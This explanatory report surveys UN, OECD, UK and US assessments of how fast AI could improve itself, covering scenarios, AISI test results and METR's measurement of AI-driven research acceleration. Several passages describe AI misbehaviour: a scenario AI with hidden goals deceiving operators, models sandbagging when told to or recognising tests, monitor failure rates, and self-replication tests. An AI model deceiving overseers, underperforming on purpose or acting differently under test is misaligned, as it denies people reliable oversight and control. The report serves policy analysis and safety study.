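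A warning can be justified even if the danger never appears. If forecasters give a takeoff a 10% chance, they should expect no takeoff nine times out of ten. Successful precautions can also make a correct warning look mistaken. A fair test needs a prediction that could fail, and the panel proposes no such tests. One possible test is whether progress speeds up when AI does nearly all the research at leading companies. If it was no faster after two years, the warning about a feedback loop would have been a false alarm. If METR's doubling time returned to seven months, that would count against the panel's suggestion that progress is accelerating.

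In June 2026, according to Tucker and colleagues, a US export-control directive forced Anthropic to disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models worldwide for 18 days, until officials reversed it. The reversal does not prove that the alarm behind this early action was false, but outsiders had little basis for judging either decision because officials acted at their own discretion and not through a statutory process. Tucker and colleagues fear that the panel will encourage more such interventions by presenting existing regulation as unfit for frontier AI.

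### Two earlier documents

In 2023, Secretary-General António Guterres set up the High-level Advisory Body on AI, with almost 40 members from governments, companies and universities. Its 2024 final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, recommended creating the UN's scientific panel on AI. The advisory body also surveyed 348 experts from 68 countries. About seven in ten were concerned or very concerned that harms from AI would become substantially more serious or widespread within 18 months. This result is weak evidence about takeoff speed, because harm can also spread when more people use existing systems.

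A small expert group chaired by the futurist Jerome Glenn wrote the 2025 report on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks. The report was for the Council of Presidents of the General Assembly, an informal body of former Assembly presidents. The group warned that AGI could arrive within the decade, which is a claim about timing rather than takeoff speed.

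| Document | Authors | Standing | Position on speed | Policy advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory body's final report (2024) | Experts chosen by the Secretary-General | Advice to the Secretary-General | No forecast of a takeoff | A scientific panel, a global dialogue and a fund |
| AGI report (2025) | Small expert group | Advice to former Assembly presidents | AGI possible within the decade | A special session of the General Assembly on AGI |
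| Scientific panel's preliminary report (2026) | 40 experts appointed by the General Assembly | Mandate from a General Assembly resolution | Progress potentially accelerating; self-improvement possible in the long term | None |

The AGI report is the boldest of the three documents and has the least formal standing. Bengio belonged to the group that produced it and also co-chaired the scientific panel, so differences in membership cannot fully explain the difference in tone. A small group with a shared concern can agree on a date more easily than 40 people from many disciplines.

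### The response in Geneva

Bengio and Ressa presented the preliminary report at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. In the opening session, transcribed in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, Guterres warned that AI was advancing at "runaway speed". Annalena Baerbock, president of the General Assembly, noted that developers were building AI into software development. She contrasted AI with nuclear technology, which governments had deliberately slowed. Mennatallah El-Assady, who presented the chapter on AI science, spoke about verification, agents and robots but not about automating AI research.

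*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first in consultations before the meeting, while most other groups put safety first. The recurring themes listed in CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* include global divides, infrastructure, human rights and children, but not the pace of AI progress.

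Takeoff speed also matters for those priorities. At the launch, Bengio said that if AI reached a plateau soon, countries across the world would catch up quickly, but continued exponential growth would probably widen the gap. Programmes that take a decade to build expertise are much better suited to a plateau than to continued exponential growth.

The United States sent working-level officials, and a White House adviser emphasised adoption and economic growth. AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that another White House adviser, Michael Kratsios, had said in February that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI. The European Union called for a credible, independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. Tanner and colleagues also describe a later meeting of policy experts, where some saw the dialogue as the first real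 opportunity for developing countries to shape AI governance and others found it too abstract.

The dialogue has little power over the speed of AI development. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) concludes that the cooperation proposed in Geneva cannot impose binding limits on the United States or China, where companies develop almost all leading general-purpose models. The General Assembly has so far authorised only one more session, in May 2027.

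Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that the panel describes AI as if it acted independently of the people who make it. The phrase "self-improving systems" does this. Companies decide how much computing power to give automated research and whether to use its results, so they can slow or stop the self-improvement. The ITU's *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities* quotes Bengio as acknowledging in Geneva that concentrated commercial and geopolitical interests largely dictate the speed and direction of AI development.

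## Scenario exercises by the OECD and the UK government

Government planners usually describe several paths for AI progress, whereas the UN panel described only one. The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), published in February, sets out four scenarios, ranging from a plateau to AI that matches or surpasses people at most cognitive tasks. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), published in June by the UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science), adds five more. In the fastest, called Take-Off, automated AI research triggers rapid recursive improvement. Neither report gives probabilities for its scenarios.

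### How a scenario exercise works

Planners use scenarios when they cannot reliably estimate how likely different futures are. They choose the factors that matter most and are hardest to predict, combine different outcomes of those factors, write a consistent story about each combination, and test policies against every story.

The first edition of the UK scenarios, GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), explains how the team chose them. The team grouped 27 uncertain factors under five headings: capability, access, safety, use and geopolitics. It described two extreme but plausible outcomes for each heading, which gives 32 combinations. It then compared every outcome with every other, discarded combinations whose outcomes did not fit together, and kept 13. Experts voted for the five that made the most diverse and interesting set.

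If AI progress slows, a government may only need to revise its AI law in 2027 and again in 2031. In the Take-Off scenario, however, AI outperforms experts at nearly all cognitive tasks from 2029, so the 2027 rules would govern systems their drafters never considered. The government could solve this by letting the regulator bring a revision forward, which has little downside if progress turns out to be slow.

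Scenarios are not forecasts. GO-Science left new UK policy out of its scenarios so that officials could use them to test their own ideas, though it acknowledged that it was implausible that the government would do nothing before 2030. The experts who chose the final five scenarios also voted for variety rather than likelihood.

The OECD team mainly varied one factor, the rate of progress. It reviewed evidence available up to October 2025, extrapolated trends and interviewed nine experts, including Bengio and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. The team published its results as a working paper, with a notice that the opinions are the authors' own and should not be reported as the official views of the OECD or its members. GO-Science likewise states that its scenarios are not government policy.

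### The OECD's four paths

The last column of the table shows how long a software task AI could complete half the time by mid-2030.

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | How it happens | Historical analogue | Software task length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | Much like 2025: short, well-defined tasks with a lot of human help | Current methods reach their limits and nothing replaces them, or investment collapses | Speed of passenger aircraft | 4 hours |
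| Progress Slows | A useful assistant for well-defined tasks of hours or days | Researchers have already made the easy improvements, and larger models bring smaller gains | Antibiotic discovery | 2 days |
| Progress Continues | Many month-long professional tasks on a computer, with people giving general direction | Larger models or new algorithms keep up the recent pace | Moore's law | 24 days |
| Progress Accelerates | Human level or above in most or all cognitive abilities, with broad goals that AI can revise itself | Larger models, breakthroughs and AI coding assistants together | DNA sequencing | Over a month |

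Hobbs and colleagues count a month as 43,830 minutes, or about 730 hours, which is more than four months of work at 40 hours a week. The 24 days also appear to be 24-hour days, since doubling the starting value of 137 minutes eight times gives about 585 hours.

To describe each future in more detail, the team used the OECD's AI Capability Indicators, which score AI from 1 to 5 on nine human abilities, with 5 meaning roughly human level. AI researchers and psychologists helped develop the indicators, and the OECD published a trial version in mid-2025. The scores for 2030 are hypothetical.

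| Ability | Late 2024, and 2030 if progress stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Metacognition (monitoring one's own reasoning) and critical thinking | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
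| Physical manipulation | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The indicators make the scenarios more concrete. A transport ministry can see, for example, that robots lag behind people even in the fastest scenario. The team also created eight variants by changing individual scores, such as "Forgetful AI", in which memory improves little while most other abilities advance.

The indicators are of little use for assessing takeoff speed, however, because their scale ends at human level, where a takeoff begins. One variant of the Progress Accelerates scenario is superintelligence, which the team can only score as "above 5" on seven of the nine abilities.

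### The assumed rates of progress

Task lengths in the scenarios follow simple rules. In Progress Stalls, the length doubles once more and then stays flat. In Progress Continues, the length of software tasks keeps doubling every seven months. Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last in Progress Slows and 10% less time in Progress Accelerates.

Hobbs and colleagues call the 10% figure relatively arbitrary, and the fastest scenario's arrival date depends heavily on it. They calculate that this scenario would arrive in 2027 if each doubling took 30% less time than the last, in 2034 if each took 3% less, and in 2037 if the doubling time stayed constant. They do not specify what task length counts as arrival, but these dates are consistent with about 20 doublings, or tasks about a million times longer than in 2025.

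The accelerating loop in the invented example of a company whose AI does all its research also shortened each doubling time by a fixed percentage. If the first doubling takes seven months and each one after it takes 10% less, infinitely many doublings take 7 ÷ 0.1 = 70 months. A curve starting in October 2025 would therefore become infinite in 2031. By mid-2030, a doubling would take about six weeks, and the previous six months would have brought as much progress as two years at the original rate. None of this appears in the OECD team's scenario, because the team stops its projections at tasks one month long and considers task length a poor measure of ability beyond that point.

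GO-Science cites METR's finding that the software time horizon had reached about 12 hours by February 2026, the month the OECD paper came out. That is three times the level at which it plateaus in Progress Stalls, the slowest scenario. Even the accelerating curve, if it starts in October 2025, does not reach 12 hours until early 2027. The finding is hard to reconcile with a plateau at the 2025 level, although a single measurement on one type of task cannot establish a lasting acceleration.

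### AI research in the OECD's fastest scenario

In the Progress Accelerates scenario, AI research automation is one of three causes of the acceleration, alongside larger models and new breakthroughs. It takes the form of "AI coding assistants" that help human developers. In the superintelligence variant, research by AI systems is only one of several possible causes.

In favour of the scenario, Hobbs and colleagues point out that AI has already found better algorithms for data centres, chip design and AI training. Against it, they cite the conflicting trials of coding assistants that the International AI Safety Report also discusses, possible shortages of energy and of compute for experiments, and the risk that new ideas become harder to find. They do not estimate the net effect. One annex lists AI's effect on its own development as one of three key uncertainties but has sections on only the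 other two.

### Testing the historical analogues

AI progress could stall if the next generation of models were possible but too expensive to be worth building, although nobody has found a barrier of this kind for AI. Passenger aircraft became much faster between 1930 and 1960, then levelled off at about 500 knots because drag rises steeply near the speed of sound. Concorde later carried passengers at twice the speed of sound, so the limit was cost.

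Antibiotics better fit the worry about diminishing returns. Researchers discovered many between the 1940s and the 1960s, then discoveries slowed once existing methods had found the easy ones. But new antibiotics earn drug companies little, partly because doctors keep them in reserve, so weak incentives explain some of the slowdown. AI companies have much stronger incentives to keep looking.

Moore's law, the doubling of computing power on a chip about every two years, lasted for five decades. Chipmakers kept it going with larger research budgets and more expensive factories. A steady trend like this is possible even when returns to research effort are well below 1, as long as effort grows fast enough. Moore's law therefore supports the Progress Continues scenario only while AI companies can keep increasing their spending.

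The cost of DNA sequencing fell faster than exponentially between 2000 and 2020 because new methods replaced old ones. Much of the acceleration came in a few years starting around 2008, and the decline then slowed. Human engineers designed the new machines, and cheaper sequencing did not produce better sequencers. The fall in cost is therefore a good precedent for a burst of progress after a breakthrough, but not for a feedback loop.

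The four technologies are poor evidence about what happens when AI does its own research, because none of them did. They also show only that each kind of curve has occurred at least once. To learn how often technologies stall or accelerate, the team would have needed to choose its sample without regard to how each technology turned out.

### The UK's five futures

GO-Science wrote its 2026 scenarios with AISI and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It separated the effect on jobs from the uncertainty about use, making it a sixth uncertainty. It scores each scenario from 1 to 5, and a higher score means more of what is being measured, which is not always better.

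| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

In Slow Burn and Open Frontier, AI progress slows after 2028. AI has little economic effect in Slow Burn, whereas in Open Frontier cheap models that anyone can download spread business opportunities and cyberattacks. Progress continues in the next two scenarios, and AI can do most of a remote worker's tasks by about 2030. In Augmented Growth, people keep their jobs and direct teams of AI agents. In Transformation Economy, companies replace many office workers, and most of the profits go abroad.

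The three rates of progress differ in how far AI automates its own research and what effect this has. When progress slows, AI speeds up research without fully automating it. When progress continues, AI automates a large share of research, but shortages of compute and good data bring diminishing returns. In Take-Off, automation sets off "rapid recursive improvements". GO-Science does not explain why compute and data limit these improvements in the scenarios where progress continues but not in Take-Off, although this is the main point on which researchers disagree.

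From 2029, the leading systems in Take-Off outperform human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and produce decades' worth of scientific breakthroughs in years. The United States controls them through a partnership between government and companies, with China close behind. The leading system acquired hidden goals during training, and it deceives its operators and controls critical systems. Officials dismiss the warning signs because they fear losing the race.

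An annex on the evidence describes a feedback loop in which each cycle is faster than the last. It adds that full automation will probably require AI to produce original insights and master tasks whose results are hard to check. Otherwise, decision-making is likely to become the bottleneck.

GO-Science gives no doubling time for its Take-Off scenario, and its figures for current progress conflict. The introduction reports that METR's time horizon rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. That is a 180-fold increase in 23 months, or a doubling about every three months, whereas the annex gives a doubling time of about seven months.

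### What changed from the first edition

The team wrote the first edition in 2023 for the Bletchley summit, dated it January 2024 and published it in April 2025. It treated an intelligence explosion as a "wildcard", a radical outcome that was "possible, but not likely" by 2030. In the wildcard, an AI system capable of autonomous and recursive self-improvement becomes better than every human at every task. The 2026 edition includes recursive improvement in Take-Off, one of its five main scenarios, and does not assess how likely the scenarios are. Take-Off stops slightly short of the wildcard, but recursive improvement is now something every department should plan for rather than an optional shock.

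Annex C of the new edition matches old scenarios to new ones. "AI Disappoints" became Slow Burn, because GO-Science now thinks AI is unlikely to disappoint conclusively. "AI Wild West" became Open Frontier, and its capability score fell from 3 to 1. The scores are hard to compare across editions, since a score of 1 in the new edition still means AI substantially more capable than in 2026. Augmented Growth is entirely new and gives a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities. The first edition had deliberately excluded largely favourable futures.

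Take-Off replaces two earlier scenarios that both scored 5 for capability. For safety, "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge" scored 4 and the other scored 1. Merging them removed the comparison between a fast takeoff with fairly safe AI and one with dangerous AI. A policy that fails in Take-Off might fail because progress is too fast, because AI resists control, or because countries refuse to cooperate. Annex A helps by describing the three rates of progress separately, so officials can combine the fastest one with their own assumptions about control and cooperation.

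### An explosion or a faster trend?

| | OECD: Progress Accelerates | UK: Take-Off |
|---|---|---|
| Level of AI | Human level or above in most or all cognitive abilities by 2030, with superintelligence as a variant | Above experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029 |
| Role of AI in AI research | Coding assistants make growing contributions | Automated research triggers recursive improvement |
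| Stated pace | Each doubling of task length takes 10% less time | Decades of scientific breakthroughs in years |
| Control over AI | Not a theme | AI secretly resists control |
| After 2030 | Not covered | Growth, jobs, conflict and possible catastrophe |

Take-Off includes the feedback loop that an intelligence explosion requires. But the compression that GO-Science describes concerns science in general, not AI progress, and millions of AI workers doing research could speed up science even if AI itself had stopped improving. Take-Off therefore outlines an intelligence explosion but doesn't give the numbers needed to check it, and its outlook to 2040 doesn't cover how much further AI's abilities rise.

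In the OECD's Progress Accelerates scenario, AI progress follows a faster trend with several causes. The assumed curve would become explosive around 2030 if it continued, but the OECD team does not extend it that far or attribute the trend mainly to AI research.

The two exercises are not independent support for a fast takeoff. Hamish Hobbs, who drafted the OECD paper, later advised on or reviewed the UK scenarios, and an AISI researcher was among the nine experts the OECD interviewed. The two teams also describe the robots in their fastest scenarios in almost the same words.

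### Scenarios without odds

Scenarios of similar length and detail can look equally likely. A reader who treated them that way would give the fastest scenario a 25% chance in the OECD paper, which has four scenarios, and 20% in the UK paper, which has five, but these percentages reflect only how many scenarios each team wrote.

The OECD team had some evidence that the four scenarios were not equally likely. When it asked experts what they expected by 2030, their answers matched the Progress Slows and Progress Continues scenarios. All of them considered a wide range of outcomes plausible. Some included superintelligence in that range, while others doubted that AI would reach human ability even within decades. Hobbs and colleagues report these expectations in a later chapter but not in their executive summary, where they do mention that the experts had little confidence in their predictions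 and agreed that nobody could rule out any of the four scenarios.

GO-Science argues that scenarios are for deep uncertainty, where even the range of possible outcomes is unknown and more data will not show how likely each outcome is. The scenarios also overlap, and one can turn into another, so their probabilities would not have to add up to 100%. Planners can also argue that officials who see one future as the most likely tend to prepare only for that one.

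This reply works for measures that help in every scenario or cost very little, but it is weaker for expensive measures that help in only one. For example, a precaution that costs £1 billion in every scenario and prevents £20 billion of harm only in Take-Off would be worth buying if the chance of Take-Off is above 5%. Officials would have to decide whether the chance is above 5%, even if they could not agree on an exact probability.

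People who use the scenarios also make their own assumptions about how likely each one is. The Department of Health and Social Care assumed high AI capability and tested its policies only against Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. In effect, it gave a slowdown no weight without having to defend a probability estimate.

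## Tests and technical papers by government AI institutes

Institutes that test AI systems can measure part of how fast AI is improving. The UK's AISI has found steep growth in the length of software and cyber tasks that AI can complete by itself. In November 2026, it also published a primer on how AI companies use AI to build AI. AISI's tests show whether a system can do a given task, but they don't measure how much AI speeds up a whole company's research. The most direct public evidence on that speedup comes from METR's study of Anthropic's internal data.

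### What AISI measured

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* came out in December 2025 and focuses on models released between 2022 and October 2025. It appears to be the only edition so far, so its newest results are more than a year old.

The tests of "autonomy skills" are the closest to AI research automation. One group of tasks covers simplified AI R&D, because AI that did this work well could dramatically speed up AI development. The other groups cover simplified self-replication, in which a system copies itself onto other computers, and more basic skills that hazardous abilities build on. However, the autonomy milestone AISI highlights concerns software engineering, which is only one part of AI research.

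| Test | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Software tasks that take an expert at least an hour | Under 5% success, late 2023 | Over 40% success, mid-2025 |
| Length of cyber tasks completed half the time | Under 10 minutes, early 2023 | Over an hour, mid-2025 |
| Cyber tasks at apprentice level | Under 9% success, late 2023 | 50% success, 2025 |
| Eleven self-replication tasks | Under 5% success, early 2023 | Over 60% success, summer 2025 |

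According to the summary, performance in some areas doubles every eight months. This figure describes only the length of cyber tasks that models complete half the time, not AI research or performance in general. AISI calls eight months an upper bound, so the true doubling time may be shorter. An eight-month doubling time produces roughly a twelvefold increase between early 2023 and mid-2025, for example from five-minute tasks to hour-long ones.

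AISI relied on experts' estimates of how long each task would take a person. If the experts overestimated every task by 50%, the doubling time would stay the same, because every estimate would be too high by the same factor. If they overestimated long tasks more than short ones, AI would seem to improve faster than it really did.

AISI considers it plausible that these trends will lead to artificial general intelligence in the coming years, but warns readers not to treat the report as a forecast.

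### Why the scores are hard to interpret

A model's score depends partly on its scaffold, the software that lets it use tools and break a task into steps. AISI spent two weeks improving the scaffold of one leading model, and the model's success rate on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The best scaffold needed about 13% as many tokens as an unoptimised one to reach a 25% success rate. AI companies have more time and a stronger incentive than a government tester to build scaffolds for their own research, so their systems may be more useful in-house than AISI's scores suggest.

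Other results suggest that AI is less capable on long projects than its scores on short tasks imply. Models could retrieve the DNA sequences needed for a plasmid, a small ring of DNA used in genetic engineering, but struggled to design a whole one and sometimes joined the sequences in the wrong order. AISI also built a simulated computer network with nine targets, each requiring several actions. Models increasingly reached the easiest of the first three targets but seldom reached the other two.

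Small error rates add up over a long project. If a project has ten steps and a system gets each one right 90% of the time, it gets all ten right only 35% of the time. A system that notices and corrects its own mistakes would do better, so this skill may matter more for research than a higher score on individual steps.

A success rate of 40% is also ambiguous. If a system has a 40% chance of succeeding on each attempt at any task, five attempts give it a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. A company that can check answers cheaply could then treat the task as nearly automated. If the system instead always succeeds on 40% of the tasks and always fails on the rest, extra attempts don't help. AISI usually ran each task ten times per model, so its results for individual tasks should show which case is closer.

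Test results can also mislead if a model isn't trying to do well. In 2025, AISI found that some models could deliberately underperform when told to, but it had no evidence that they did so spontaneously. According to ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German blog post, AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, told the prime minister in a November 2026 letter that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra recognised tests in 85% of runs, even though the testers had tried to disguise them. A model that recognises a test may still do its best, but testers can be less sure that a low score means low ability.

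It is also harder to measure how long longer tasks take a person, because testers must either pay someone to work on a month-long project for a month or rely on an estimate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) concludes from METR's tests of public models that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Official tests could therefore become less informative just as AI research automation speeds up.

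### What AISI means by recursive self-improvement

AISI published its primer on 30 November 2026, the same day the government released the directors' letter. The primer defines AI R&D automation as the growing delegation of research work to AI. AI agents already write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments, and in some projects they propose and test their own ideas. People still set priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. AISI reserves the term recursive self-improvement (RSI) for a process that needs no human intervention.

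This definition depends on who does the work, not on how fast progress is. If AI did 99% of a company's research but still needed a person to choose the most promising results, that would not be RSI, even if progress were many times faster than today. A fully automated loop would be RSI even if each improvement took longer than the last. RSI in this sense is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for an intelligence explosion.

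Whether a company has achieved recursive self-improvement (RSI) is less clear when its AI could do all the research but its rules require a person to approve each training run. The AI could make progress without that person's help, so this is arguably RSI. But the person could still stop the process, which matters a great deal for control.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* uses the term more broadly, for an AI system that makes itself meaningfully more capable and then uses the improved version to make further improvements, even if people are still involved. The think tank says that this property is already emerging at frontier AI companies, whereas AISI describes a stage that automation could reach in principle. Because their definitions differ, the two organisations could disagree about whether RSI has begun even if they agreed on the facts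 about today's AI.

AISI's narrow definition usefully separates today's partial automation from a future without human researchers, but it would be a poor trigger for regulation. Research could become much faster long before the last person left the process, and a company could avoid a rule based on it by keeping one employee in a minor role. A rule based on how much of the research AI does, or on how fast models improve, would apply earlier and be harder to avoid.

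### The risks of automated research

AISI says that it is uncertain how far and how fast automation will go, and that progress could slow down or speed up. Its first concern about a speed-up is that abilities with both civilian and harmful uses, including those needed for cyberattacks and the misuse of biology, would arrive sooner. Defenders would then have less time to fix vulnerable software or prepare for an outbreak.

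AI progress could also outpace efforts to measure what AI can do, assess the risks, and develop and test safeguards. If the pace of progress doubles, the results of a three-month round of tests will be as outdated when they come out as six-month-old results are now. Testers could use AI to speed up their work, but people would still need to decide whether a safeguard was good enough.

AISI adds that as AI does more of the work, each generation of AI has more influence on the next. For example, a model that writes the training data and tests for its successor could pass on a fault and also fail to detect it. Automation could also help with oversight, because AI can check far more code than people can. But when GPT-6.2 Astra monitored another model, it missed 19% of known rule violations, according to ai-monitor. It missed 51% when it could also read the other model's written reasoning, so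 more information does not necessarily make a monitor more reliable.

### What AISI can ask of companies

In its primer *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published in October 2026, AISI argues that rapid progress has outpaced several of the practices companies use to manage risk, especially because risks now emerge while companies are still developing a system. The primer covers steps developers could take, but AISI cannot require them and says it is not seeking to impose requirements. It wants to work with companies on best practice that could later inform formal standards.

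AISI also depends on the companies for access. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, it has no legal power to make them share models, and its arrangements for testing models before release have come under threat. Relying on the companies' goodwill gives AISI a reason to be careful about what it publishes, which may help explain why the Trends Report presents general trends and does not compare individual companies.

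Testing a model shortly before release is also late if the main concern is models doing AI research. According to ai-monitor, the directors' letter says that companies use their most capable models internally for months before any government institute gets access, and never release some of them. A model could help to build its successor during that time, and even a perfect test before release would then come after that work had begun.

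Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that ten other countries, including France and Japan, have set up organisations similar to AISI. Scientists also worked across borders on *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), whose contributors include an official from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and researchers from Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Lab. They contributed as individuals, so the document does not commit their governments or employers to a view on takeoff speed.

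### From task scores to research speed

*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the feedback loop into three links. A more capable model supplies more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces a more capable model. Task tests are evidence about the first link. They cannot show whether the extra labour has enough compute, or how much further improvement a given amount of research will bring.

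Even the evidence for the first link is indirect. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, METR researcher Charles Foster called a benchmark of self-contained tasks with easily checked answers an early warning sign because there was a "big gap" between the benchmark and what AI R&D would require.

The second link depends heavily on compute. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model in which the speed of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Labour includes work by both people and AI. The table applies this formula to a company where AI has quadrupled total research labour.

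| Compute for research | Speed of software progress |
|---|---|
| Falls by 20% | 1.9 times as fast |
| Stays the same | 2.1 times as fast |
| Doubles | 2.9 times as fast |
| Quadruples | 4.0 times as fast |

All four rows could describe the same AI system with the same test scores. The first row could describe a company that takes chips away from experiments to run its AI researchers. The formula is only one way to model research, and it may overstate how much extra labour helps. If experiments become a strict bottleneck, extra labour will eventually add almost nothing.

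METR avoided some of these problems by looking at results. It used Anthropic's internal data to compare how fast the company's models had improved in different periods, and found that the pace on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, as The Verge reported. The uncertainty is large. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range as about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. A year's progress at the old pace would take about nine months at the bottom of that range and four months at the top.

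Progress can speed up for reasons other than AI. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI, a share Tadepalli puts at 80%. But if AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to give them more compute. Tadepalli calculates that accounting for this extra compute reduces AI's share to less than half.

Under the formula, AI would have had to multiply research labour by about 3.5 to double the speed of progress if compute had stayed the same, but only by 2 if compute had also doubled. This difference matters for the future because a company can copy its AI researchers much faster than it can build data centres.

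The distinction also matters for Anthropic's safety policy. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the policy counts acceleration as dramatic if progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the increase is plausibly due to AI and not to compute or other inputs. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, concludes that Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. This is a reasonable reading of METR's central estimate, but the lower end of the range is well short of a doubling.

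Davidson considers METR's findings strong evidence that full automation will come sooner and more moderate evidence for an intelligence explosion. The doubled pace is evidence against the view that a compute shortage stops AI from speeding up research at all, but the shortage could still become a problem later. Some new algorithms may also work only in larger training runs, in which case software progress would slow if companies could not keep scaling up training.

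### The company data that would close the gap

Part of AISI's primer covers evidence that would help governments and the public track automation. Chan and colleagues want companies to report four indicators: how much of their R&D they have automated, how fast AI is progressing, how they allocate R&D spending, and whether and how they use AI in high-stakes research decisions. They also suggest that governments place auditors inside the companies. The table describes more specific data that would help connect task tests to the speed of research.

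| Company data | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|
| Share of research work AI does, and how closely people supervise it | Whether AI does whole projects or only the kind of short task that appears in tests |
| Dated test scores for internal models | How fast the best models improve, without the delay before release |
| Compute used for experiments, for large training runs and for running AI researchers | How much of the faster progress comes from additional chips |
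| Number of human researchers over time | How much of the growth in research labour comes from AI |
| Important decisions made by AI, and the share of its work that people check | Whether people still direct the research |

Companies would need to use the same measure. One company might report the share of tasks AI completes and another the share of working hours it saves, and these can differ widely. If AI mostly runs experiments that researchers would otherwise have skipped, it could complete a third of all tasks while saving them very little time.

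Experiments could fill part of the gap. AISI already compares people who use AI with people who do not. In one study, people without a scientific background wrote laboratory instructions for recovering a virus, and those who used a leading AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible instructions as those who used only the internet. A similar study of AI researchers would measure how much AI helps them in practice. It would not measure effects on the whole company, such as competition between projects for the same chips, so governments would also need the data on compute.

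Much of this information already exists, but companies want to keep it secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions. Full disclosure would at least let other experts check METR's reasoning, but it would not settle everything, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

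A House of Commons committee asked Anthropic for the full version of the report. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December because the information was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other AI developers. White accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026), who chairs the committee, replied the same day that these concerns did not rule out sharing the report in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December.

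## Intelligence and national security analyses

The US intelligence agencies' unclassified Annual Threat Assessments from 2023 to 2026 discuss AI mainly as a tool for rivals and as the object of a race with China. None of the four AI passages covers the possibility that AI could speed up its own development. But elsewhere in the US government, a 2024 presidential memorandum asked testers to check whether AI models could automate the development of other dangerous models, and a 2025 law ordered the Pentagon to study the path to AGI.

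### The annual assessments from 2023 to 2026

| Edition | How the agencies treat AI | Closest point to takeoff speed |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | One of several fast-spreading technologies that rivals could exploit | Technology is spreading faster than governments can prevent dangerous outcomes |
| 2024 | A tool of rivals and an economic contest | AI can help to design new technologies |
| 2025 | A race with China and a battlefield tool for Russia | China wants to be the most influential AI power by 2030 |
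| 2026 | A race with China | People must keep control of the machines |

In 2023, the agencies warned that faster supercomputers raised the risk of "technology surprise", because adversaries could use them to overcome old obstacles in research. They worried that this would strengthen rivals' armed forces and technology industries, but did not apply the same reasoning to AI research.

A year later the agencies wrote that new models were "moving AI into its industrial age", with large economic effects for "winners and followers", according to CyberScoop's *Intelligence officials warn pace of innovation in AI threatens US*. The article also reports a warning that technological innovation in general was accelerating. The agencies described generative AI as a way to discover and design new technologies, such as drugs in China. This is not quite a feedback loop, since finding drugs faster does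 not improve the next AI model.

The 2025 edition focused more on competition. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) compares the last three editions and finds that the 2025 edition treated Russia's use of AI on the battlefield, particularly against drones, as a greater concern than Russian deepfakes. The 2025 edition also highlighted a Chinese national strategy to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030.

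In March 2026, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) gave AI its own section, next to quantum computing. The agencies called AI a defining technology of the century and noted that armed forces had already used it to influence targeting. They named China as the most capable competitor, citing its talent, data, government funding and foreign partnerships. They mentioned AI research and development only in a paragraph on advanced chips, which make it possible to train the largest models at speeds that might otherwise be out of reach.

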